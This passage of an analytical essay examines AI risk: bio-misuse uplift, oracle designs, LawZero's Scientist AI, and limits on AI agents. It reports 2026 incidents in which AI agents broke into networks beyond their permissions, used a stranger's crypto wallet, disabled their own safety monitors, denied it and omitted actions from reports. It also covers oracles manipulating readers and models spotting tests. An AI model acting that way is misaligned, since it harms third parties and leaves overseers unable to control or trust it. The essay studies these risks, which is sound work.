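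Vetting reduces this problem because the developer learns things about the user that it can't learn from the question. A university laboratory, for example, can show what it works on and who is responsible for it. But an approved user may turn out to be dangerous, and someone who steals the model's weights can avoid vetting. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards.

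Developers have even less control over open-weight models, such as Beam, because anyone can download the weights and retrain the model to stop refusing. Many of these models refuse little even before retraining. When Reflection AI gave 13 of them 398 high-risk biological requests, Beam refused about 65 per cent, but ten refused 36 per cent or less. Someone whom Anthropic turned away could therefore try another model, though it might be less capable.

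Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" partly because comparable models were already available. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer compares its new model only with existing ones, each model can be slightly more dangerous than the last without any appearing to add much risk.

### Obstacles other than knowledge

An attacker who has the knowledge must still obtain materials, do skilled work and avoid discovery, and a chatbot's answer may not get him past any of these obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposed checks on orders for synthetic DNA rely on the need for materials, since a supplier can refuse an order even if no developer can keep dangerous knowledge from spreading.

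Invented figures show how much this argument can establish. Suppose an attacker has to overcome four obstacles, and his chances with each are independent:

| Situation | Knowledge | Materials | Skill | Secrecy | Successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10% | 20% | 20% | 25% | 1 |
| AI supplies knowledge | 80% | 20% | 20% | 25% | 8 |
| AI also improves skill | 80% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 12 |
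| AI supplies knowledge, but materials are harder to get | 80% | 2% | 20% | 25% | 0.8 |

The other obstacles keep success rare, but AI still makes it eight times as likely. Strict control of materials more than cancels that increase. So the argument is strong if at least one obstacle is very hard to overcome and AI can't help with it, but not if all the obstacles are moderate.

AI could also increase the number of attempts by making the work look manageable. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people with AI were more likely to start the tasks. If twice as many people attempted an attack, twice as many would succeed, even if AI didn't improve each person's chances.

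The evidence on the other obstacles is mixed. In Anthropic's exercise with catastrophic biological scenarios, teams reported the least help with obtaining materials and with production, which supports the argument. But experts who tested the model on chemical weapons thought it gave valuable help with acquisition and secrecy, including on points a scientist might overlook. In computer tests, Mythos 5 also got past some of the screening DNA suppliers use, though not reliably. Nobody placed an order or tried to make anything, so these tests can't show whether the plans would have worked.

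Better evidence would come from a laboratory trial that used current models, kept a comparison group without AI, and included people with some scientific training. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1.4-fold increase, from 6.6 to 9.2 per cent, the trial would need roughly 1,600 people in each group. Researchers could learn more from fewer people by measuring steps that perhaps half of them can complete. They could test controls on materials separately by placing harmless orders that ought to raise suspicion and counting how many suppliers refuse them. Investigators' records of why past plots failed would also help. AI advice could make a large difference if most plots failed because the plotters lacked instructions, but it would matter less if most failed because someone noticed the plotters or they could not get materials.

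## Can an AI answer questions without aims of its own?

Besides being misused by people with harmful aims, a system that only answers questions might have aims of its own and give whatever answers furthered them. Supporters of these systems, known as oracles, have often replied that they wouldn't need any goals. In a 2008 essay, *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that they would, because a very capable AI needs goals to decide how to think. It has to choose which information to gather, which methods to try and which of countless possible replies to give. He also expected it to improve its own code. A person who answers "7:30" when asked the time may not notice wanting anything, but she looked at a watch she had bought for that purpose.

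Yudkowsky feared the side effects of a powerful search by a system that doesn't share human values. An oracle, meaning an AI built to answer questions, could, for example, fill the universe with tiny users who ask tiny, easy questions. He thought that getting an oracle to affect the world only through its answers, in the way its programmers meant, would be a hard safety problem in itself, though he did not claim that building one was impossible.

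Yudkowsky's argument shows that an oracle has to search, but not that it has to search for ways to change the world. A program that looks for a mathematical proof may try billions of steps, but it keeps only the valid ones, and it can't make an invalid step valid by influencing a reader. A program that looks for answers users will approve of is more worrying, because it can succeed by flattering them. Yudkowsky also pictured an AI that rewrites itself, whereas with a language model, the developers' software does much of the searching during training, so the developers choose what to score. But training might still produce a model with a goal nobody chose.

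### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed two oracles on deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, that something it could say would lead people to release it, and that release would earn it the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle that maximised its reward would say whatever got it released.

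Their "counterfactual oracle" has no reason to. After it answers, chance determines whether anyone will see the answer. Usually people will, and the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero before they read it. Occasionally there is an "erasure", in which the software hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

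I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true value of whatever the question asked about, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a score for accuracy. If S is −(F − o)², the oracle gets the best average score by giving its honest estimate of F. Only erased answers count, so its best answer is what it would expect to happen if nobody ever read it. A manipulative answer earns nothing. If people read it, the reward is zero whatever they do next, and if they don't, it can't influence them.

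The protection has several drawbacks. The erasures have to be real, so a ministry that asked about next year's tax revenue would sometimes have to do without the answer. It couldn't ask a second oracle instead, because the first might anticipate this and base its answer on a world in which people had read the second's. The oracle also learns only from erasures. If 1 per cent of answers are erased, the ministry has to ask 100,000 questions for the oracle to learn from 1,000. And the automatic system must be able to score the answer. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors would test the treatment even after an erasure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imaginary world that the system uses to plan its answer, so users wouldn't lose real ones.

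An AI's answers can also become wrong because people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. With training, the network's error on unread predictions fell to zero, but its error on the ones people read did not. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true for that company, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but the training did not reward the network for making it.

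For some questions this is an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can use to prevent the predicted outcome. If a department will overspend by 9 million unless someone intervenes, the minister wants to know that figure in order to prevent the overspending.

More seriously, the design assumes that the oracle pursues the reward its operators set. If training gave it some other aim, erasures would do little good, because people would read most of its answers and might act on them.

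### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", limits what the oracle can say. People write a list of answers they are confident are safe, and the oracle picks one. In the simplest case, it can say only yes or no. The list gives some protection even if the oracle has an unintended aim, but the oracle could still pick the worst answer on the list.

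Long lists of possible answers are hard to check. Officials could read 1,024 possible messages before using the system, but there are 456,976 possible strings of four letters. To save work, they might ask two oracles for half an answer each, with 32 options apiece, which gives 1,024 combinations. But two halves that are harmless separately could be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this only if people can score the first oracle's half and shut it down before they ask the second. For the same reason, a single oracle must earn its reward separately for each answer, or it could plan a series of answers that are safe individually but dangerous together.

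People read these answers before the oracle gets its reward, so it can gain by making an answer come true. If it names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy that share and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer doesn't change when people hear it. "Which two bids pay for the same bridge?" meets this condition, but "Which bank will customers abandon?" doesn't, because customers may leave a bank after hearing it named.

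This oracle can also help with questions that no automatic system could grade. Suppose a ministry wants to know which research project to support. It could fund the oracle's choice and another project chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, even if that judgement was subjective. The ministry would have to pay for the random project, and it would see only an answer such as "project 12", with no explanation. This stops the oracle from swaying the minister with a persuasive argument, but it also leaves her with no reasoning to check.

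### Predictions that change what happens

The bank and share examples involve performative prediction, in which people act on a prediction and so change how likely it is to come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews examples from banking and medicine. A bank predicts that a borrower will default and charges her a higher interest rate, and the extra cost makes her default. A hospital predicts that a patient will soon return, so staff give him extra care and he stays well. A model predicts that a patient will die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and he dies. The model would look accurate if this prediction were checked against hospital records.

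*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) lists performativity, the influence of a prediction on the outcome it predicts, among the fundamental problems with oracles. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) is concerned instead that several different answers may each come true if given, which leaves the oracle to choose among them. He doesn't want to remove the oracle's influence, because people consult it in order to act on its answer.

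He imagines a founder who asks an AI oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how hard everyone works and how much money the company raises. If the oracle announces 0.1, the chance of success becomes 0.1, and if it announces 0.9, the chance becomes 0.9. An answer of 0.8 would also be accurate, but it is unstable, because a slightly different number would start a drift towards 0.1 or 0.9. Since all three answers are accurate, accuracy can't settle which one to give, and the oracle's choice sets the company's chance of success.

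Heitzig gives a formula for how the real chance depends on the announcement. The formula can be used to calculate how an oracle would score if its developers judged it on what actually happened. The last column shows the average squared error, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

| Announced chance | Real chance after the announcement | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
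| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

When an oracle's prediction affects whether a company succeeds, the oracle scores best by announcing a probability of 0 or 1. Neither prediction comes exactly true, but both make the outcome more certain and so easier to predict. The score is the same whether the oracle nearly guarantees the company's success or nearly guarantees its failure. An oracle that learned from this score could come to push people towards predictable outcomes, even if no one gave it a political or commercial goal.

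Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer avoids this incentive, but Heitzig objects that the founder knows she will read it, so the question describes a situation she won't be in. In his example, her chance would be 0.4 if the oracle declined to answer, so a counterfactual oracle might well say 0.4. Once she and her investors read that, the real chance would fall to 0.31. His objection is strong when the outcome depends on what readers believe, but weak for a rainfall forecast. For a warning, people may need a prediction of what will happen if nobody reads it.

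### Answering with a range

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities that a rule fixes in advance. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if the founder adopted all or part of it as her belief. The oracle reports the smallest such set, and the Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that one exists. If the answer has no effect on events, the set contains a single probability.

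Under some further assumptions, the oracle can report a simple range and find it by repeated calculation. It starts from 0.4, the chance if it says nothing. Announcing 0.4 would lead to 0.31, announcing 0.31 would lead to about 0.23, and the numbers continue down towards 0.1, so the answer is "between 0.1 and 0.4". One assumption is that a higher announcement never lowers the real chance. Another is that the reaction to a range never falls outside the reactions to the single numbers in it. Heitzig's detailed version of the founder breaks this second assumption, because ambiguity unsettles her. The smallest set then runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with scattered points up to 0.40.

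The rule takes the choice away from the oracle, but it isn't neutral about the founder's future. She would read that her chances were 0.4 at best and might give up, although an announcement of 0.9 would have come true. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling value, which here gives "between 0.1 and 0.9". This treats the good and bad outcomes alike but tells her much less. He calls the choice between the versions a real modelling decision, which the designers still have to make.

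The rule also depends on good estimates of how people would react to announcements that the oracle never makes. Only the announcement it does make has an observable result, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate reactions to the others. If the oracle had an aim of its own, it could distort these estimates so that even an impartial rule would produce a biased answer.

### LawZero's Scientist AI

Much of the earlier work on oracles tried to contain a machine that might already have aims. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), most of them affiliated with LawZero, propose training a machine that is very unlikely to acquire aims. They call the design Scientist AI. They suspect that today's models pick up human drives by imitating human writing, and that rewarding the models for replies people approve of makes the problem worse.

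Their design starts with software that marks every record as either an observation or a claim. Direct measurements, results of computations and proven statements count as observations, and almost everything else counts as a claim with a source and a date. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that states that its product is safe. The record is evidence that the company said so, but whether the product is safe is a separate question. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the record shows only that someone wrote them.

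Developers then train a model, the predictor, to estimate how probable statements are. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which is what an ideal reasoner would believe after starting from a broad set of possible explanations and taking all the data into account. The predictor should be calibrated, so that about 70 per cent of the statements it gives a 70 per cent chance turn out to be true. A second model, the Explainer, generates candidate hidden facts that would account for the records. Whenever someone claims x, the candidates must include "x is true". Suppose forty laboratories report that a drug lowers blood pressure. One fact about the drug would explain all forty reports, so training the predictor to look for good explanations encourages it to learn about the drug as well as about how laboratories write.

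During training, developers must never reward, rank or select a version of the predictor because of what its answers cause. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. The predictor may learn to forecast the effects of answers, including its own, but it is not rewarded for causing them. Developers can't train it on users' approval, as they do in Oberman's model of growing reliance. They also can't release several versions and keep the one whose forecasts prove most accurate, because some forecasts might be accurate only because people acted on them. They can add the observed results of an answer to the data only for a new training run.

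Finally, a scaffold controls what leaves the system. Before it releases an answer, it asks the predictor how likely some specified harm is if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It withholds the answer when

L(harm if released) − L(harm if withheld) ≥ α

where L(p) is the log-odds of a probability, ln(p/(1 − p)), and α is a limit that people set. For example, if releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the difference is about 0.69, and a limit of 0.1 would block it. This assumes that saying nothing is the cautious choice, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. A doctor waiting for advice in an emergency might disagree.

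The scaffold also handles performative predictions. For the founder, the predictor would calculate what follows from each announcement, and the scaffold would choose among 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 by a written rule. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold could choose the answer with the lowest predicted harm. Heitzig offers another rule, though he notes that it produces a set of answers, while their scaffold releases only one. With either rule, something outside the predictor still influences the founder's future, but people can audit the rule and argue about it.

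### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

Bengio and colleagues' main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than an agreed amount. The theorem says that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones overall. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training raises that share within a group. If R is one in a billion and C is at most 1,000, the chance that a trained predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the limit is 1, which is true of any probability.

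The proof is only a few lines long and assumes that C is finite and that training can reach only kinds of predictor that random weights had some chance of producing. The wider safety case also requires that R and C are small, that nobody chose the data or the starting beliefs to steer events, and that even the ideal predictor is safe enough behind the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues argue for these points informally or assume them.

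They expect R to be small because serious harm would take many mistakes that fit together. Suppose a company uses the predictor to screen a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, the chatbot might have to send each of them 100 unsafe replies, and the predictor would have to pass all 10,000. If 1 predictor in 100 would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made them all would be

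0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards the harm, so training could make dangerous predictors more common only by accident.

The figure of 10^−20,000 is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. One false assumption could cause all 10,000 mistakes. A predictor that treated flattery as harmless might approve every flattering reply to every user. If 1 predictor in 100 did this, R could be close to 1 in 100. Bengio and colleagues recognise that their estimate could fail if harmful patterns of error were common among predictors with similar scores. They also require training to include questions about harm, so a false assumption like this should lower the predictor's accuracy, provided the data contain evidence against it.

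Nobody can measure R directly among predictors as accurate as trained ones, where it matters most. Networks with random weights give almost random answers, so researchers couldn't find enough accurate ones to count the dangerous ones among them. C is no easier to measure, because a predictor has to learn how lying works to predict liars, and it is unclear whether this would make its own answers more likely to deceive. Bengio and colleagues say that a search for dangerous predictors could disprove a claim that R is small but couldn't confirm it.

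### Steps that could fail

Marking the data is the least developed part of the design, although everything else depends on it. Bengio and colleagues state what the marking must achieve but do not provide a finished method. Deciding what counts as an observation is difficult. A temperature in a published table is a measurement, but it is also an author's claim, and the author may have copied it wrongly or invented it. Marking nearly everything as a claim is safer, but it leaves the predictor with few plain facts outside mathematics and science. The predictor then has to learn what "x is true" means mainly from statements whose truth is not given.

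The predictor could learn the wrong meaning of a statement. Suppose every expert believes that a dam is sound because they all rely on the same faulty survey. "The dam is sound" and "experts believe the dam is sound" then explain the records equally well. Bengio and colleagues expect measurements, contradictions and sources in many languages to distinguish the two meanings, which is plausible when such evidence exists. They suggest testing the predictor with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they concern a fact or a claim. They also concede that a model might contain knowledge that never appears in its explanations.

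The ban on rewarding consequences is hard to check from outside. Bengio and colleagues state it as a mathematical condition. If two futures are equally likely given everything in the past, swapping them should make no difference to training. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and a prediction that it will probably rise makes it more likely to rise. A predictor could steer the number to 5 by predicting a rise whenever it is below 5 and a fall whenever it is above 5. The condition rules this out, because any pull towards 5 would need an equal pull towards −5. But a predictor could meet the condition and still steer the number to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The finished predictor may also not meet the condition exactly, since Bengio and colleagues impose it on training and accept that an imperfect predictor can make lopsided errors.

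Developers could also let the effects of a predictor's answers shape later predictors without changing the training software. Suppose a company trains a new predictor every six months and drops any design whose answers lead customers to cancel. No single training run rewards popularity, but after ten years the surviving designs would be the ones customers liked. Bengio and colleagues' principle forbids using the results of deployment to select later predictors. A company would find that rule much harder to follow than a rule about one program.

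The guardrail checks one answer at a time, but small risks can add up across answers. If each answer raises the log-odds of a harm by 0.01, 500 answers could together raise them by 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148. The chance of a one-in-a-million harm would then rise to about one in 6,800. Bengio and colleagues accept that designers must check or assume that the total stays within an agreed limit. One option they suggest is dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers.

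### What the argument leaves out

Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, which honest answers can make easier. They also exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. For example, a predictor with no aims could still underestimate maintenance costs if the ministry's records were poor. The minister could also still come to rely on such a predictor.

Third, the theorem doesn't cover agents built on the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes these agents as the direction of LawZero's current research. In the arrangement Lu and Bengio describe, a scaffold plans and proposes actions and the predictor estimates their risks. If the scaffold proposed installing a software patch, for example, the predictor would estimate whether the patch would fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. These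 estimates could make an agent safer, but the theorem would not show that the agent was safe. The theorem also doesn't cover several predictors that interact.

Neither the July paper nor Lu and Bengio's later account reports any experiments. Bengio and colleagues have not tested their argument that a predictor could keep all the predictive ability of an ordinary language model. They would not start the real predictor from an existing language model, but they think retraining one with their data and objective could provide early evidence. If the design proved less useful than ordinary chatbots, commercial pressure would discourage its use.

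Heitzig's founder suggests a cheap early test. Researchers could simulate a market in which several prices are self-fulfilling and some are easier to predict than others. They would train one predictor on what happened after its own announcements, and another on fixed records without rewarding it for the consequences of its predictions. If only the first came to favour the easily predicted prices, that would support LawZero's account of where unwanted aims come from. If both did, the ban on rewarding consequences would not be enough to prevent such aims, even in a simple simulation.

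## Do the limits hold as systems grow more capable?

The fourth condition requires the system and its role to stay as designed. Owners can break it by lifting a limit. Even an AI with no aims of its own could do serious damage if its owner later gave it a bank password and a careless instruction. A system can also break the condition by becoming able to get around an unchanged limit. Several AI agents exceeded their limits in 2026, but they had tools and could act on their own, so these incidents test limits on access and resources, not whether it is safe to let an AI give advice.

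### What each limit bounds

Limits on permissions, spending, computing power and network access each prevent a different kind of harm, as the finance ministry's payment system shows:

| Limit | Example | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The model can pay listed departments but can't add a new payee | The kinds of action the system can take | Bad use of the actions it can take |
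| Spending | 20 million a month | The money it can lose before the ceiling resets | Harm that costs nothing, such as deleting records |
| Computing power | Half an hour of calculation per bid | How long it can work on a problem, and how many copies can run | Harm it can do quickly |
| Network access | A connection to the payment system only | The outside systems and people it can reach | Harm to the payment system |

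Least privilege sets all four by starting from nothing and adding what the task needs. A model checking whether two bids pay for the same bridge has to read the bids, but it doesn't have to edit them, see staff salaries or use the web. The rule is harder to apply to a broad task. An agent that has to find out why school repairs are late might need contracts, emails and the builders' websites, and nobody can say in advance which ones. An official who doesn't want the agent to stop and ask every few minutes will give it access to everything.

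A spending ceiling also bounds less than it seems to. The most that a group of agents can lose is

number of agents × ceiling per period × periods until someone notices

One agent limited to 20 million a month can lose 60 million if the ministry takes three months to discover the fault, and ten such agents can lose 600 million.

Limits on computing power may matter as much as passwords and payment ceilings, though they get less attention. OpenAI found that the agents mainly responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face had used an extremely large amount of reasoning. They were taking a test of 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. A cap on the computing power used for each task might have ended many of these attempts before the agents looked for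 answers elsewhere, but it would also have stopped some honest attempts that were about to succeed.

OpenAI has since applied least privilege more strictly. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents in training still get the browsers and programming tools they need, but no connection to the live internet. They practise browsing in an "offline world" of saved web pages and can communicate only with authorised agents. The company says live access isn't necessary for training or for most evaluation. If so, any agents that had it before October had more access than their tasks required.

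### Why owners lift limits

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that owners will turn tools into agents because agents are worth more. Someone who asks for driving directions wants to get somewhere and would rather not drive at all. An investor can't use even excellent advice about which share to own for the next few microseconds, because he can't act on it in time.

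Branwen's economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take most of the time. Suppose the ministry's model takes 10 minutes to assess a bid and an official takes 10 minutes to check its work. Removing the official would make the process twice as fast. If a better model needs only 1 minute, removing her would make it 11 times as fast. Keeping her therefore slows the process by a larger factor as the model gets faster, even though she does her job as well as before.

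A person's contribution to accuracy can shrink as well. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters did well by choosing among several programs' suggestions. By about 2007, human errors, even misplaced clicks, increasingly decided games. Chess suits his argument because every game has a result, so players can learn whether the human helped. A ministry might never find out whether its officials' changes improved the budget, so it could keep a reviewer who adds nothing or dismiss one who prevents disasters.

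Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns faster if it can choose what data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think. He offers a proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose not to act when acting doesn't help. Branwen acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has had enough experience to learn when not to act. The proof also compares only how well systems do their tasks, not how much harm they do when they fail. Many of his examples are choices inside a calculation, such as which part of an image to examine closely. An adviser could make all of those choices on an isolated computer, so they don't justify letting it act in the world, for example by making payments.

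The economic argument is the stronger of the two, but its force depends on how much an organization gains from speed. A trading firm that waits for human approval loses to one that doesn't. A finance ministry divides its budget once a year and has no rival, so it gains little by finishing in a day instead of a month. Branwen accepts that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents, though he expects the pressure to continue. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly attributes developers' work on agents to demand from users and the money to be made.

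The adviser itself may recommend that it be allowed to act. *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical tool that has to find the best plan for reaching a goal with the resources its owner controls. One of those resources is the AI, which may be better at the work than anyone else. If the minister asks how to stop late payments to departments, the most accurate answer might be to let the model make the payments. The model could give that answer without any hidden wish for power, and the minister would have good reasons to accept it.

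Writing on confinement has mostly asked whether people could keep a very capable AI in a box, and has seldom asked why they would go on wanting to. *Thinking inside the box*, for example, assessed physical barriers and ways to shape an oracle's motives. But a perfect box is no use if its owner opens it. The problem gets worse as the number of owners grows. Suppose ten organisations each have an oracle, and each has a 5 per cent chance in any year of turning it into an agent. The chance that at least one does so within a year is

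1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40 per cent

and within ten years it is over 99 per cent. One reply is that the confinement only has to last for a few months, while a single owner uses the oracle to work out how to build something safer. That may be right, but it turns a permanent restriction into a race, and it gives whoever owns the oracle an extraordinary amount of power in the meantime.

#### Limits that remain only on paper

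A limit can also stop working while the rule that imposes it stays in force. Many agents ask for a user's approval before they run a command or send a message. A user who has approved 500 harmless requests has little reason to read the next one. Helming and Marsh would detect such rubber-stamping by asking whether the approver can name any alternative they considered. That test suits a policy paper better than a stream of small technical requests, where the only alternative may be to refuse. Writing in June 2026, Helming and Marsh acknowledged that their examples might not fit agents, which some people were already urging governments to adopt.

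A shortage of reviewers can have the same effect. Branwen gives the example of the US Air Force, which struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to supervise its growing drone fleet. He saw signs that the pressure was turning them into rubber stamps. Under such conditions, an organisation can give up human control without deciding to, by expanding its fleet faster than it hires pilots.

### How a talking model becomes an agent

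An owner who wants an agent can add a scaffold to the model that people use for conversation, as the ministry did for payments. The scaffold gives the model a written goal and a list of tools, then calls it in a loop until the model writes that it has finished or the scaffold reaches its step limit.

The loop lets a model try again after it fails, so it can succeed reliably at something it rarely manages in a single attempt. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of finding a way around some restriction each time it tries. A person who asked it once for a method would almost always get a useless answer. An agent that could make 200 independent attempts and see which one worked would succeed 98 per cent of the time. Its owner might have tested the model in conversation and concluded that it was bad at this, which is true only of single attempts.

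Models can also acquire abilities that nobody specified. Branwen had thought the danger of goal-directed behaviour in tools was mostly theoretical until he saw GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict text, imitate agents. OpenAI's July agents are a more recent example. The company trains some agents to work together on a shared task, and it believes that others generalised from this to cooperating without permission. Unauthorised cooperation and complicated forms of cheating both became more common during the training of one model that later contributed to the incident, and the training then rewarded the cheating.

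The agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days, but the cheating didn't improve their scores. According to OpenAI, most of them already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scoring software would require more. Engineers may therefore leave gaps if they design limits on the assumption that an agent will attack only when it would benefit, because an agent can be skilled at breaking into computers and still badly misjudge whether doing so will help.

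METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has measured how quickly agents' abilities are growing. It estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (released August 2025). METR later estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

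METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the series can no longer measure the strongest models. A model that succeeds half the time is far too unreliable for a ministry to trust with payments. But that success rate is enough for an agent trying to escape a test environment, since its failures may have no consequences for it. An agent that can pursue a plan all day can do more with permission to use a shared computer than one that loses track after a few minutes.

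### The incidents of 2026

Failures of network limits led to the most serious known incidents. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest training runs. In June, an agent reached the web even though it knew it had no permission to use it, and continued after its task was over. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent in training got past its network restrictions on 20 September and contacted another company's chatbot.

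The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that Anthropic, Meta and British government researchers had disclosed problems like OpenAI's. Together, the disclosures described models that left their test environments during cybersecurity tests and broke into other companies' networks.

Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes two other cases from June in which permissions failed. OpenAI classed both as critical. A model that was supposed to look up public information entered an organisation's internal system, downloaded 147,451 rows of private data and didn't report this to the people evaluating it. Another downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused its request.

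A spending limit on an agent's own account is no protection if the agent can spend from someone else's. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, reports that a model ran out of money for a programming task, paid with test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet, and left this out of its report.

Permission to use the web can be too broad. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such cases. The researchers then found traces of agents on other sites. According to Fortune (2026), they think these agents had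 permission to use the web, unlike the ones that attacked Hugging Face. If the agents only needed to read web pages, least privilege would have meant giving them read-only access.

Every other limit on an agent depends on monitoring, even though monitoring doesn't restrict the agent directly. In October, two of OpenAI's agents switched off or weakened the monitoring of their own work, and one then denied it, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors*. OpenAI doesn't know whether they were following other instructions too eagerly or have some tendency to evade monitoring. The alerts were off either way, though the fix depends on the cause.

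OpenAI often discovered incidents late. Financiarul reports that the company's public list had 19 incidents as of October, most from May or June, and that OpenAI had discovered three of the four June cases only in August or September. An automatic evaluator in the hospital case marked the agent's answers right or wrong but didn't consistently flag what the agent had done to get them. If training then rewards those answers, it also reinforces the methods used to get them. Yoshua Bengio suggested in September that this had helped cause the Hugging Face incident.

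Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because the available totals don't include how often agents stayed within their limits. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and some deception. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). California's attorney general counts more than 80 occasions when OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are OpenAI's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The three totals measure different things, and they will rise if companies search their records more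 thoroughly, even if agents behave no worse.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, without internet access. It had also decided in September not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what kind of work it had done.

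This is evidence against the simplest version of Branwen's argument. A company that earns its money from AI held back a product because the product had exceeded its authority, while the company was raising funds and competing with Anthropic. But the delay lasted less than two months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and charged developers 20 per cent less than for GPT-6 Astra. It also plans to keep training offline only until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and has not said what would count as better.

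Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new models refuse more cybersecurity requests by default, which OpenAI admits makes them less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. Owners do sometimes accept a worse product in exchange for safety. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for helping to improve AI systems. Before using it more widely inside the company, OpenAI built Control Room, a central system that monitors its models and can stop them.

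Some of the faults that held back GPT-6.1 Astra may remain. Infobae reports that both GPT-6.2 models more often omit obstacles they met from descriptions of their work, and that in early tests they were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to bypass their rules. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when someone was testing it. A model that behaves better in tests may be safer or just better at noticing them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that GPT-6 Astra is reliable in every setting.

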